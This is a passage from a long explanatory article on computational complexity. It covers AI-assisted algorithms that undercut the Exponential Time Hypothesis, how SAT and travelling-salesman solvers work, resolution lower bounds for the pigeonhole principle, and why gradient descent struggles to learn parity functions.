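
| Algorithm | Formulas | Rival | Where the proved bound could start to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, by combining tables | Limited number of clauses per variable | Trying every assignment | Over 2^(10^9) variables and clauses together |
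| OpenAI's, by combining tables | One clause per variable | Best older algorithms | About 2^(4.4 × 10^10) clauses |
| Anthropic's, as published | One clause per variable | Best older algorithms | 2^33,858 clauses |
| Anthropic's, improved | One clause per variable | Best older algorithms | About 2^420 clauses |
| Anthropic's, improved | Any 3-SAT formula | Best older algorithms | About 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables |
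| Any "grid" algorithm of Anthropic's type | Any 3-SAT formula | Best older algorithms | Not below about 2^6,000 variables |

The 2^6,000 in the last row is therefore a limit on a family of algorithms, including undiscovered ones, and Anthropic's own algorithm falls far short of it. Better constants would not help much. To beat the older algorithms on general formulas, Anthropic's algorithm has to shrink its exponent by a factor of about 10,000. That factor grows only like √log K, so log K has to be around 10^8. Even an ideal algorithm in the family would shrink the exponent by a factor of at most log K, so it would still need a K with thousands of binary digits. An algorithm outside the family might do better, but *Lowered crossover points* argues that it would need a kind of construction that no known method provides.

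Other improvements look smaller in theory but matter much more at realistic sizes. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (Gaspers, 2026) gives a faster way to choose the fewest points in a network so that they form a connected group and every other point is next to one of them. For n points, the fastest known algorithm that used little memory took about 1.8619^n steps, ignoring smaller factors, and the new one takes about 1.6991^n. That is still exponential, but for 100 points it cuts the number of steps from about 10^27 to 10^23.

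Impagliazzo was therefore right to tell AFP that there would be "no immediate consequences for almost all people" (The Standard, 2026). He added that a first breakthrough usually leads to improvements, and that future improvements might require stronger encryption.

### What happened to the lower bounds

Anthropic estimated that more than 800 published papers relied on ETH, according to GeekWeek. Daniel Lokshtanov, who works on such lower bounds, said about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, which cited a WIRED article.

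Most of the bounds need only a small change. Brunner and colleagues propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(n^(1−ε))) steps for any fixed ε above zero. A running time of 2^(n^0.99) would refute it, but the new algorithms do not, because √log n grows more slowly than any power of n, even n^0.01. Under this assumption, the bounds for map colouring and many other problems still hold with slightly smaller exponents. For the travelling salesman problem with n points in the plane, ETH had ruled out running times of 2^o(√n), and the older hypothesis still rules out 2^(n^0.49).

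Some lower bounds have lost their support even though no one has found a faster algorithm. One example is the problem of picking one person from each of k rows of k people so that all those picked know one another. Trying every choice takes k^k = 2^(k log k) steps, and ETH implied that no algorithm could greatly reduce the exponent k log k. The Satisfiability Hypothesis is too coarse to give this bound. But the 3-SAT algorithms are not known to beat it, because, as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains, direct translations into SAT produce either clauses that get longer with k or too many variables.

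A variant of the strong version, for formulas whose clauses can be of any length, is still open. Backurs and Indyk's argument assumes this variant, so their bound for comparing texts holds if the variant is true.

### Why SAT solvers cope with very large formulas

Practical SAT solvers use none of these algorithms. Williams said in the Mediafax interview that people solve SAT "all the time in practice", for instance to verify designs. Engineers turn a question such as "can this chip ever give a wrong answer?" into a formula, sometimes with millions of variables, and a solver often settles it in minutes or hours.

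Most of these solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which dates from the 1990s. The solver gives a variable a trial value and works out what follows. Suppose a formula contains these three clauses, among thousands of others:

- not a, or b
- not a, or c
- not b, or not c

If a is true, the first two clauses force b and c to be true, which violates the third. So a must be false, and the solver adds "not a" to the formula as a new clause. A simpler program that set 100 unrelated variables before trying a might run into the same contradiction under each of their 2^100 combinations. The new clause prevents the solver from setting a to true again under any of them.

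This works well when contradictions involve only a few variables, as they often do in formulas from engineering. A chip consists of modules with limited connections, and its inputs determine everything else. In 2003 Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman looked for what they called backdoors, small groups of variables that make the rest of the formula easy to solve once they have the right values. One formula from logistics planning had 6,783 variables and a backdoor of only 12, which have 4,096 possible combinations of values. The solver still has to discover which variables matter, and one common method is to favour those involved in recent contradictions.

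Random formulas have no such structure. The hardest have about 4.26 clauses per variable, a ratio at which roughly half are satisfiable. One with a few hundred variables can take a good solver longer than an industrial formula with a million. MIT course notes warn that some practical formulas are also too hard for the solvers. Clause learning provably takes exponential time on some simple families of formulas.

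The number of variables is therefore a poor guide to how hard a formula is to solve. This matters for Kennaway's argument against AGI. Planning and design contain many NP-hard problems, but to show that a machine could not handle them, Kennaway would have to show that the cases it meets are more like the random formulas than the industrial ones.

### Exact tours of 85,900 cities

There are (n − 1)!/2 round trips through n cities. For 85,900 cities, that number has more than 386,000 digits. Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method in 1962 that takes about n^2 × 2^n steps, or about 10^25,868 for 85,900 cities. For points in the plane, theorists later found an algorithm that runs in 2^O(√n) time. Even if the constant hidden in the exponent were one, this algorithm would need about 10^88 steps for the same number of cities.

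David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal, William Cook and colleagues solved the 85,900-city problem using about 136 years of processor time, or roughly 10^19 elementary steps, spread over many machines. The "cities" were places on a custom computer chip that a laser had to visit.

They succeeded because one can prove that a tour is the shortest without checking most of the others. Suppose there are two villages of three houses each, with houses in the same village 1 km apart. The shortest distance between the villages is 10 km, and two separate pairs of houses are that far apart. A round trip uses two roads at every house. If this is the only requirement, the shortest choice is a 3 km loop in each village, or 6 km in total. So no tour is shorter than 6 km, but this bound is weak because two separate loops are not a tour.

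We now add the requirement that a tour use at least two roads between the villages. A tour of six houses uses six roads. At least two of them must now be 10 km or longer, and the other four are at least 1 km each, so every tour is at least 24 km long. One tour is exactly 24 km long, so no tour is shorter, and the other 59 don't need to be checked.

George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson used this approach in 1954 to solve a problem with 49 cities. Modern programs first allow solutions that include fractions of roads, because linear programming can easily find the shortest of these. They then repeatedly add requirements that every real tour meets but the current solution violates, and compute a new lower bound on the length of a tour. If the bound stops rising before it reaches the length of the best known tour, the program picks a road and considers separately the tours that use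 it and those that do not. It can discard either group as soon as that group's bound exceeds the length of the best known tour.

This search branches less when the bound and the best known tour are better, and both are usually excellent. For points scattered at random in the plane, a basic version of the bound is typically within 1 per cent of the shortest tour's length. Keld Helsgaun's program, which improves a tour by repeatedly exchanging a few roads, found the 85,900-city tour before the others proved it optimal. Helsgaun has also found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that is at most about 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest.

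The record for exact solutions has risen less than one might expect from the growth in computing power. In 2025 Cook, Helsgaun and two colleagues found the quickest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved it optimal. That is slightly fewer stops than the 2006 record, but it was the largest problem anyone had solved using travel times on real roads.

Worst-case guarantees are much weaker than this. In 1976 Nicos Christofides described a fast algorithm whose tours are never more than 50 per cent longer than the shortest possible tour, provided that a direct trip is never longer than a detour. In 2020 Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan became the first to improve this guarantee for the general case, by about 10^-36 of the shortest tour's length.

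### Other barriers that moved in 2026

Two more hardness assumptions had been disproved earlier in October. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, searches inward from both ends for two others that cancel it, which takes about n^2 steps. All-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n^3. Theorists had assumed that nobody could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude discovered the algorithm and checked the main results in Lean, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

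The algorithm multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers but computes only a small selection of the entries in the result. It starts from a 1982 method for computing all the entries and leaves out the operations not needed for that selection. Theorists had already translated 3SUM and shortest paths into this task to argue that the task was hard. When it turned out to be easier than they thought, the same translations gave faster algorithms for both problems and many others.

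The practical gain is again tiny. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2 per cent below n^2, and the new 3SUM bound would not halve the number of steps until n reached about 10^376. Route planning on road maps never needed the improvement in shortest paths. Each junction has only a few roads, so running an ordinary route search from every junction takes about n^2 log n steps for n junctions, far fewer than n^3.

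The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, turned out to be true. It concerns systems of conditions such as "x and y differ by 3, counting round a clock with 7 hours", where the value of one variable determines the other. If all the conditions can hold together, a solution is easy to find by choosing a value for one variable, following the consequences, and trying another value if they clash. The problem becomes difficult when a few conditions have to fail. According to the conjecture, if the clock is large enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which 99 per cent of the conditions can hold from systems in which at most 1 per cent can, and likewise for percentages even closer to 100 and 0.

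OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October, with a Lean version, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The proof settles how well fast algorithms can approximate many other problems. One is dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a polynomial-time algorithm that gets at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum number of links. Khot and three colleagues later showed that, if the conjecture holds, any better guarantee is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do better than 87.8 per cent in the worst case.

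Encryption also relies on hardness assumptions. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They have not published their methods.

### P versus NP

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. The disproof of ETH does little to settle the question, because the new algorithms are still very far from polynomial time. A proof that P ≠ NP would make Kennaway's 2008 answer unconditional.

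Experts disagree about how close a proof of P ≠ NP is. After a run of AI results in complexity theory, Aaronson wrote on 25 November that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far off. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, also believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to live to see a proof by a human or a machine. He gave his reasons in June in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. A proof has to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including ones that don't resemble a search. No one has proved, for example, that the answer to a question about a network can't be read from some numerical property that might seem unrelated to it.

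The only general way theorists know to deal with arbitrary fast programs is to run them, as the program D does in the proof that chess is intractable. They have known since 1975 that this technique cannot settle P versus NP by itself. Fortnow suggested starting with easier questions, such as showing that no algorithm solves SAT in about n^2 steps, and predicted that people would fail at those too. In December, after the autumn's results, he stood by the prediction about P versus NP.

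## Automated reasoning and the pigeonhole principle

Clause learning, the method inside most modern SAT solvers, can often solve industrial formulas with a million variables. Yet it struggles with a 156-variable formula that encodes the question of whether 13 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 12. The answer is obviously no, but in 1985 Armin Haken proved that the number of steps the solvers' kind of reasoning needs to reach it grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. His proof does not rely on any assumption about P and NP. Unlike generalized chess, which is itself a hard problem, this problem is easy, so the failure to scale comes from the method.

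### The resolution rule

Resolution combines two clauses when one contains a variable and the other contains its negation. The earlier example of clause learning included the clauses "not a, or b" and "not b, or not c". If b is false, the first clause requires a to be false, and if b is true, the second requires c to be false. Either way, "not a, or not c" holds, and resolution adds this as a new clause.

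When a formula has no solution, repeated resolution eventually produces two clauses such as "x" and "not x". Combining them leaves the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. A derivation that ends this way is called a refutation and proves that the formula has no solution.

Suppose there are three pigeons, A, B and C, and two holes. Let A1 mean that pigeon A is in hole 1, and so on. The claim that the pigeons fit without sharing takes six variables and nine clauses:

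- A1 or A2
- B1 or B2
- C1 or C2
- not A1, or not B1
- not A1, or not C1
- not B1, or not C1
- not A2, or not B2
- not A2, or not C2
- not B2, or not C2

Resolving "A1 or A2" with "not A1, or not B1" gives "A2, or not B1", which means that if B is in hole 1, A must be in hole 2. Three more steps, using the clauses about C, give "not B1". Four similar steps give "not B2". Two more steps combine "not B1" and "not B2" with "B1 or B2" to reach the empty clause, for a total of ten.

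For n holes and n + 1 pigeons, the formula has n(n + 1) variables. It has n + 1 clauses that require every pigeon to have a hole and n^2(n + 1)/2 that forbid two pigeons from sharing one. With 100 holes, the formula has 10,100 variables and 505,101 clauses, which is not large compared with industrial formulas.

### Why every refutation is long

Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no polynomial bounds the length of the shortest resolution refutation of the pigeonhole formulas. As stated in *Lecture 20* (Nordström and de Rezende, 2023), the result is that, for some constant δ > 0, every refutation takes at least 2^(δn) steps once n is large enough. *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* (2011) attributes the difficulty to counting. A clause can express only that at least one of several conditions holds, so a statement like "these n pigeons do not fit into those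 n − 1 holes" is very awkward to write in clauses.

Pavel Pudlák found a simpler proof in the form of a trial. The Defendant insists that each pigeon has its own hole. The Prosecutor asks questions such as "is pigeon 5 in hole 3?" and notes the answers, but may cross notes out. The Prosecutor wins when, according to the notes, two pigeons share a hole or a pigeon has none. The Prosecutor has a bad memory and so relies on an instruction book with a page for every set of notes that could arise.

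A resolution refutation, read backwards, is such a book. The Prosecutor starts at the empty clause with no notes. If a clause came from resolving two others on some variable, the Prosecutor asks about that variable, moves to whichever of the two clauses the notes now contradict, and crosses out the notes on any variable not in that clause. The Prosecutor eventually reaches one of the original clauses, with notes that contradict it. A short refutation would therefore give a thin book.

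To show that the book must be thick, suppose the Defendant secretly puts n/4 random pigeons into n/4 random holes and answers accordingly. Whenever the Prosecutor's notes on another pigeon are extensive enough to rule out half of the holes, the Defendant reserves a free hole for it. This strategy fails only if all n/2 holes still open to such a pigeon are taken. The secret placement takes at most n/4 of them, so at least n/4 are reserved for other pigeons on which the Prosecutor has extensive notes. Some page must therefore contain extensive notes on at least n/4 pigeons.

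Such a page fits only an exponentially small share of the possible placements, because about n/16 of its pigeons also belong to the secret placement, and each one's secret hole matches the notes at most about half the time. The book must work against every possible placement, so it needs exponentially many pages.

The constants in this proof are weak. It gives a lower bound of at most (3/2)^(n/32) pages, which doesn't reach a million until there are about 1,090 holes. The true growth is faster, but *Resolution Trees with Lemmas* (2008) cites refutations with about 2^n × n^2 steps, which sets an upper limit.

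### From resolution to SAT solvers

In the earlier example, the solver learned "not a" from three clauses. Resolution derives this in two steps, first deriving "not a, or not c" and then combining it with "not a, or c". Every clause that a clause-learning solver learns can be derived this way. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) explains that the learned clauses amount to a resolution refutation, so the solver cannot finish in fewer steps than the shortest such refutation. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (2011) shows that writing out the intermediate resolution steps lengthens the proof by at most a factor equal to the number of variables. Haken's bound therefore applies regardless of how the solver chooses its next variable or how fast the computer is.

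Clause learning is nearly as strong as resolution. According to *Limits of CDCL Learning via Merge Resolution* (2023), an idealized solver that makes the right choices can reproduce any short resolution refutation with only a polynomial increase in length. Finding those choices is hard in general. In 2019 Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved that finding a refutation even polynomially close in length to the shortest is NP-hard.

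Solvers become slow with far fewer than 1,090 holes. *Hard Instances on Demand* (2026) reports times for a formula with 132 variables and 738 clauses, the same size as the formula for 12 pigeons and 11 holes. Kissat, a leading solver, took 36.2 seconds, and MiniSat, an older one, had not finished after 60 seconds. Shah, Byrnes and colleagues tested formulas with up to 40 holes in *Learning Short Clauses via Conditional Autarkies* (2025) and found that the running time of CaDiCaL, another leading solver, grew exponentially. *On Tackling the Limits of Resolution in SAT Solving* (2017) describes clause-learning solvers as "known not to scale" on such formulas, which is close to the wording of the 2008 challenge.

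### Cook's way out

Stephen Cook had published a short proof of the pigeonhole principle in 1976, nine years before Haken's theorem. It uses extended resolution, which is resolution plus a rule that lets the reasoner introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for a combination of old ones. The old variables determine the new variable's value, so introducing it cannot rule out any solution.

Cook used such definitions to remove one pigeon and one hole. Suppose that pigeons A, B, C and D claim to fit into holes 1, 2 and 3. Remove D and hole 3. If another pigeon was in hole 3, move it to the hole that D has left. The new variable A1′, meaning that A is in hole 1 after the move, has this definition:

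A1′ is true exactly when A1 is true, or A3 and D1 are both true.

The same pattern defines A2′, B1′ and the others. Each of the three remaining pigeons still has a hole. A pigeon that was in hole 1 or 2 stays there. If A was in hole 3, then D was not, so D was in hole 1 or 2 and A takes D's place.

No two of them share a hole, either. Suppose A and B both end up in hole 1. If neither moved, they were already sharing hole 1. If both moved, they were sharing hole 3. If only B moved, it took D's place in hole 1, so A and D were sharing that hole. The original clauses forbid all of these arrangements.

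Each of these checks takes only a few resolution steps, and together they derive the formula for three pigeons and two holes, written in the new variables. Repeating the process leads to two pigeons in one hole, an immediate contradiction. The table compares the length of Cook's proof with that of the resolution refutations, which take about 2^n × n^2 steps. The lengths for Cook's proof come from the exact formula in Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022), *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*.

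| Holes | Clauses in the formula | Cook's proof, in added clauses | Resolution, about 2^n × n^2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 561 | 3,685 | 102,400 |
| 20 | 4,221 | 49,420 | 4.2 × 10^8 |
| 50 | 63,801 | 1,708,925 | 2.8 × 10^18 |
| 100 | 505,101 | 26,169,100 | 1.3 × 10^34 |

Grosof and colleagues cut the proof for 100 holes to 2,456,527 clauses. They kept Cook's definitions but added others that express "at most one pigeon per hole" more compactly, and used a somewhat more powerful proof system.

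### Solvers that count or use symmetry

Another approach is to reason with sums. *Boolean Satisfiability* (Hirsch, 2026) describes a method called cutting planes, which treats true as 1 and false as 0. In the example with three pigeons and two holes, the clauses about hole 1 become A1 + B1 ≤ 1, A1 + C1 ≤ 1 and B1 + C1 ≤ 1. Adding them and dividing by two gives A1 + B1 + C1 ≤ 1.5. The sum is a whole number, so it is at most 1. The same is true for hole 2, so the two holes hold at most two pigeons, but the other clauses require them to hold three.

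Symmetry gives an even quicker answer, without any search by the solver. The holes are interchangeable, so with five pigeons and four holes we can call pigeon 1's hole number 4. Anders, Codel and Heule (2026) extend this idea in *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT* to require that pigeon 2 is in hole 3 or 4 and pigeon 3 is not in hole 1. Since pigeon 1 has hole 4, pigeon 2 must take hole 3, pigeon 3 hole 2 and pigeon 4 hole 1, which leaves no hole for pigeon 5.

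Their tool, satsuma, detects such symmetries by turning the formula into a network and looking for ways to relabel the network that leave it unchanged. In a test on 5,344 formulas from past competitions, about a second of preparation with satsuma helped to solve 67 that CaDiCaL alone could not solve in 5,000 seconds. *Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat* (2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, reports a 22 per cent improvement in CaDiCaL's average score on the 2025 competition formulas. A combination of satsuma and Kissat won the main track of the 2026 competition, solving 276 formulas, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026).

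Shah and colleagues built a solver, CAUTICAL, that discovers useful clauses on its own, such as "pigeon 1 is not in hole 2, or pigeon 2 is not in hole 1". Resolution cannot derive this clause from a formula that has solutions violating it, but adding it is safe because swapping the two pigeons turns any such solution into one that satisfies the clause. CAUTICAL's running time on pigeonhole formulas grew only as the cube of the number of holes. It stayed about the same when the researchers renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, while the same changes took an earlier solver of this type, SaDiCaL, from cubic to exponential growth. The gain on other problems was small. Of 1,089 competition formulas, CAUTICAL solved 754 and CaDiCaL solved 749.

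### Finding the right concept

Clause learning therefore meets the 2008 challenge, if "scale" means scaling in practice. But Haken's theorem is only weak evidence against AGI, because the exponential proof length comes from reasoning only with the variables in the original formula. A reasoner that is allowed to define new concepts can avoid it. People define new concepts all the time, and the child who answers at once is using the concept of number.

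However, the child did not have to invent numbers, while a reasoner that is allowed to introduce definitions still has to work out which ones to introduce. With ten holes, the formula has 110 variables, and there are 647,460 ways to fill in a definition of Cook's form, "u, or both v and w", even without negations. Cook's first step uses 90 of these definitions, and choosing 90 blindly would mean considering about 10^385 sets. Cook avoided this search by seeing that a single rule about moving pigeons generates all 90.

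A richer language may still not suit the problem. For example, the reasoner could use parities, which are statements that an odd or even number of certain variables are true. *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle in resolution* (2026) shows that refutations are still exponentially long for a version of the problem that writes each pigeon's hole number in binary.

Some solvers do introduce definitions automatically. SBVA-CaDiCaL, the overall winner of the 2023 competition, adds a new variable when this lets it replace a repeated pattern of clauses with fewer clauses. This rule is narrow, and nobody knows an efficient procedure for finding useful definitions in general. In 1998 Jan Krajíček and Pudlák showed that a procedure that efficiently found extended-resolution proofs whenever short ones exist would break RSA, a widely used encryption system. Some formulas may have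 no short proof even with new definitions, although nobody has proved this for any family of formulas.

AI systems can now supply many of the missing ideas. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, write a separate solver for each of 189 families of formulas, at an average cost of $37 per solver. One solver recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and refutes them by counting rooks and rows, which is the pigeonhole argument. Including the time to check answers, the specialised solvers were on average about five times as fast as the best of four competition winners for each family.

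Green and colleagues found that these solvers succeeded by combining known algorithms, not by inventing new ones. Some were also brittle. On one family, a solver scored 10,000 times worse than its rival because of a single shuffled formula, unlike any used during its development. Solvers for many other families coped with shuffling. The $37 is therefore the price of recognising where a published idea applies. Finding a new concept could cost far more, and this experiment did not measure that cost.

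## Learning the parity function: perceptrons and gradient descent

A neural network learns its own concepts from examples, without being given definitions like Cook's. The parity function is the best-understood case in which this kind of learning fails. A string of bits has odd parity if it contains an odd number of 1s, and even parity otherwise, so 0111 is odd and 0110 is even. A program can easily compute parity by starting with "even" and switching its answer each time it reads a 1, which takes one bit of memory for a string of any length.

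Parity is hard to learn because knowing only some of a string's bits doesn't help determine its parity. Suppose the first three of four bits are 011. The parity is even if the last bit is 0 and odd if it is 1, so someone who has seen only the first three bits has to guess, as does someone who has seen 59 bits of a 60-bit string.

### Perceptrons

Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early learning machine, in the late 1950s. Its units each test a simple condition on some of the inputs and output 1 or 0. The machine multiplies each unit's output by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes only the weights and the threshold.

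*Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) examines how many inputs each unit must receive for different tasks. Three inputs per unit are enough to test whether a figure made of black points is convex, because a nonconvex figure has a white point somewhere between two black ones. But for parity on n inputs, at least one unit must receive all n.

The essay *reading perceptron book* goes through the proof. Reordering the bits does not change the parity, so a perceptron that computes parity will still work if one averages it over all orders. After averaging, the total depends only on t, the number of ones. If no unit looks at more than k inputs, the total is a polynomial in t of degree at most k. With four bits, this polynomial must be above the threshold when t is 1 or 3 and not above it when t is 0, 2 or 4. It therefore has to cross the threshold four times, but a polynomial of degree 3 can cross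 it at most three times. With n bits, the polynomial has to cross n times, so k has to be at least n.

Minsky and Papert also showed that the weights can become enormous. Suppose each unit outputs 1 only if all the inputs in some group are 1. For four bits, parity then needs a weight of 1 for each input, −2 for each pair, 4 for each group of three and −8 for all four. The string 0111 contains three 1s, three pairs and one group of three, for a total of 3 − 6 + 4 = 1. For 1111 the total is 4 − 12 + 16 − 8 = 0. Any perceptron of this kind needs weights at least this large if its total must be at least 1 for strings with an odd number of 1s and at most 0 for the rest. With 60 inputs, the largest weight is at least 2^59, or about 6 × 10^17.

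Other units avoid this problem. If the first unit tests whether at least one input is 1, the second whether at least two are, and so on, then n units with weights of 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on compute parity. Each unit takes every input, as the theorem requires. Together they form a small neural network with one hidden layer (a layer of units between the inputs and the output). Such a network can easily represent parity, but getting it to learn the right weights is difficult.

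### The 1988 warning

Rosenblatt's training rule could not adjust hidden units. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which could. *Learning Internal Representations* included the example of "exclusive or", which is the parity of two bits. A network without hidden units can't compute it from the two bits alone, but it can if someone adds a third input that is 1 only when both bits are 1. This extra input does the same job as Cook's new variables in the pigeonhole proof, and a network with hidden units can learn to produce it.

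Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, was not impressed, because the network had needed 2,232 training examples to learn a function with only four possible inputs. He wrote that he and Minsky had suggested, in a new chapter for a reissue of *Perceptrons*, that the new theories "might be built on quicksand". All the evidence came from toy problems, and no analysis showed that the networks would still perform well at realistic sizes. He thought the field had missed the warning in *Perceptrons* that networks, like brute-force search, "scale very badly".

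Tesauro and Janssens (1988), in *Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning*, tested this on parity. For n bits they used a network with 2n hidden units, trained it on all 2^n strings in turn until the network got every one right, and tuned the settings separately for each size. For up to five bits they averaged the results of 10,000 training runs per setting.

| Bits | Training examples needed, on average | Passes through all the strings |
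|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 24 |
| 3 | 265 | 33 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 75 |
| 5 | 4,100 | 130 |
| 6 | 20,000 | 310 |
| 7 | about 100,000 | 800 |
| 8 | about 500,000 | 2,000 |

The number of examples grew roughly as 4^n for n bits. With Quickprop, a faster training rule, networks later learned eight-bit parity in about 170 passes, but the number of passes still roughly doubled with each extra bit. Tesauro and Janssens concluded that backpropagation should be used only for problems in which small groups of inputs are already informative.

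The warning was right about parity but badly wrong as a forecast about neural networks in general, since backpropagation also trained AlphaZero and GPT-6 Astra. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) notes that performance is frequently observed to improve simply with more data, longer training and larger networks. Papert was right that no theory guaranteed this improvement, but engineers scaled up their networks anyway.

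### Gradient descent and hidden parities

Backpropagation is a way of calculating gradients. Training starts with random weights and a measure of error, called the loss, averaged over examples. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

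The modern lower bound concerns a slightly different task from the one in the table. Someone secretly chooses a subset of the n positions and labels random strings by the parity of the bits in those positions. The learner sees the strings and labels and must predict the labels of new strings. There are 2^n possible subsets, and any two of the resulting functions agree on exactly half of all strings. For example, the parity of bits 1 and 2 agrees with the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3 whenever bit 3 is 0. A guess that is wrong about a single position therefore scores 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss, so the learner cannot tell from the score that the guess was close.

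Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) showed in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* that, at any setting of the weights, the gradient is almost the same whichever parity is hidden. The hidden parity affects the gradient only through its correlation with certain functions that the network computes. Because the 2^n parities are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of a function's correlations with all of them add up to no more than the function's average square, so no function can correlate well with many of them. As a result, the gradient's variance across the possible parities is at most G^2/2^n, where G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights.

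For n = 60, the typical difference is about a billionth of G. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a difference that small takes about 10^18 examples. The largest training runs could process that many short strings, but 100 bits would take about 10^30 examples, which is infeasible.

The result applies to networks of any depth or width. In an experiment with one hidden layer of 10n units, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found that accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as n grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing.

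The same limit holds for any method that learns only from approximate averages. Michael Kearns formalised such methods as statistical-query learning. The learner chooses any function of a string and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over all the data, with an error of up to τ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that each query can test only about 1/τ^2 parities. If τ is 0.001, roughly the accuracy that a million examples provide, one query can rule out at most a million. For n = 60 there are 1.15 × 10^18 parities, so the learner needs about 10^12 queries, and this bound does not depend on any unproven assumption.

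Each gradient step answers one such query for every weight, so a larger network can make up for some training time, but this takes many more weights. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) converts query bounds into minimum widths for a class of gradient-based learners. If a network starts out narrower than the minimum, the gradients are zero for many different targets, and training can't make progress towards the right one.

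### Gaussian elimination

Another algorithm finds the hidden subset almost immediately. Suppose the strings have three bits, and the learner sees that 110 is odd, 011 is even and 111 is odd. Let s1 be 1 if the first position is in the hidden subset and 0 if it is not, and likewise for s2 and s3. The examples then become three equations:

- s1 + s2 is odd
- s2 + s3 is even
- s1 + s2 + s3 is odd

Subtracting the first equation from the third shows that s3 is even, so s3 = 0. The second equation gives s2 = 0, and the first gives s1 = 1, so the hidden subset contains only the first position.

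Gaussian elimination does this systematically for n unknowns in about n^3 steps. For 60 bits, 70 random examples determine the subset with probability above 99.9 per cent, and the calculation takes roughly 216,000 steps. A learner restricted to averages needs about 10^18 examples because averaging destroys the exact relations between individual examples that elimination uses.

However, elimination needs correct labels, because it combines equations repeatedly and one wrong label can spoil the whole answer. If a small random fraction of the labels are wrong, the best-known general method, by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman, takes only slightly less than exponential time. Researchers believe that no fast method exists, and some encryption schemes depend on this. Where only k of the n bits matter, *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition* (2025) reported that no known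 algorithm handles wrong labels in time whose exponent grows more slowly than k. The huge gap between gradient descent and the best alternative therefore exists mainly for data without errors.

### Sparse parities

Restricting the learner to par
ities of k bits out of n, where k is small, leaves fewer possible functions. Thirty bits have 27,405 subsets of size four, and in principle about 15 clean examples contain enough information to identify the right one. The query bound falls from about 2^n to about n^k.

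Barak and colleagues trained networks on such sparse parities, with 10, 20 or 30 bits of which two, three or four mattered. They tried 15 network designs, batches of 1 to 1,024 examples, several loss functions, and several ways of choosing the starting weights. For every combination, with at least one of four learning rates, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps. Transformers, the type of network used in language models, also succeeded but needed batches of at least 16.

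In most runs, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then rose suddenly, although the weights had been improving all along. If the network had been searching at random, some of the million runs of one experiment would have succeeded unusually early, but none did. At the start, a typical unit responds to something like the overall number of ones, and such functions correlate slightly more with small parities than with large ones. This makes the gradient slightly larger for the relevant inputs, and over many steps these differences build up until the network can compute the parity.

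This is still slow, because the number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power that increased with k. That is close to the limit for statistical-query algorithms, and on larger problems the power was even higher. With 10 relevant bits out of 1,000, there would be about 2.6 × 10^23 possible subsets.

### Learning from intermediate steps

Parity becomes much easier to learn if the training data include partial results. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed this with small images, each containing one sloping line. The network received several images at once and had to determine whether the number of upward-sloping lines was odd or even. When it learned only from the final answer, training slowed sharply as the number of images grew, until the network made no progress even in 20,000 steps. When it also received the slope of each line as a label, 2,500 steps were enough.

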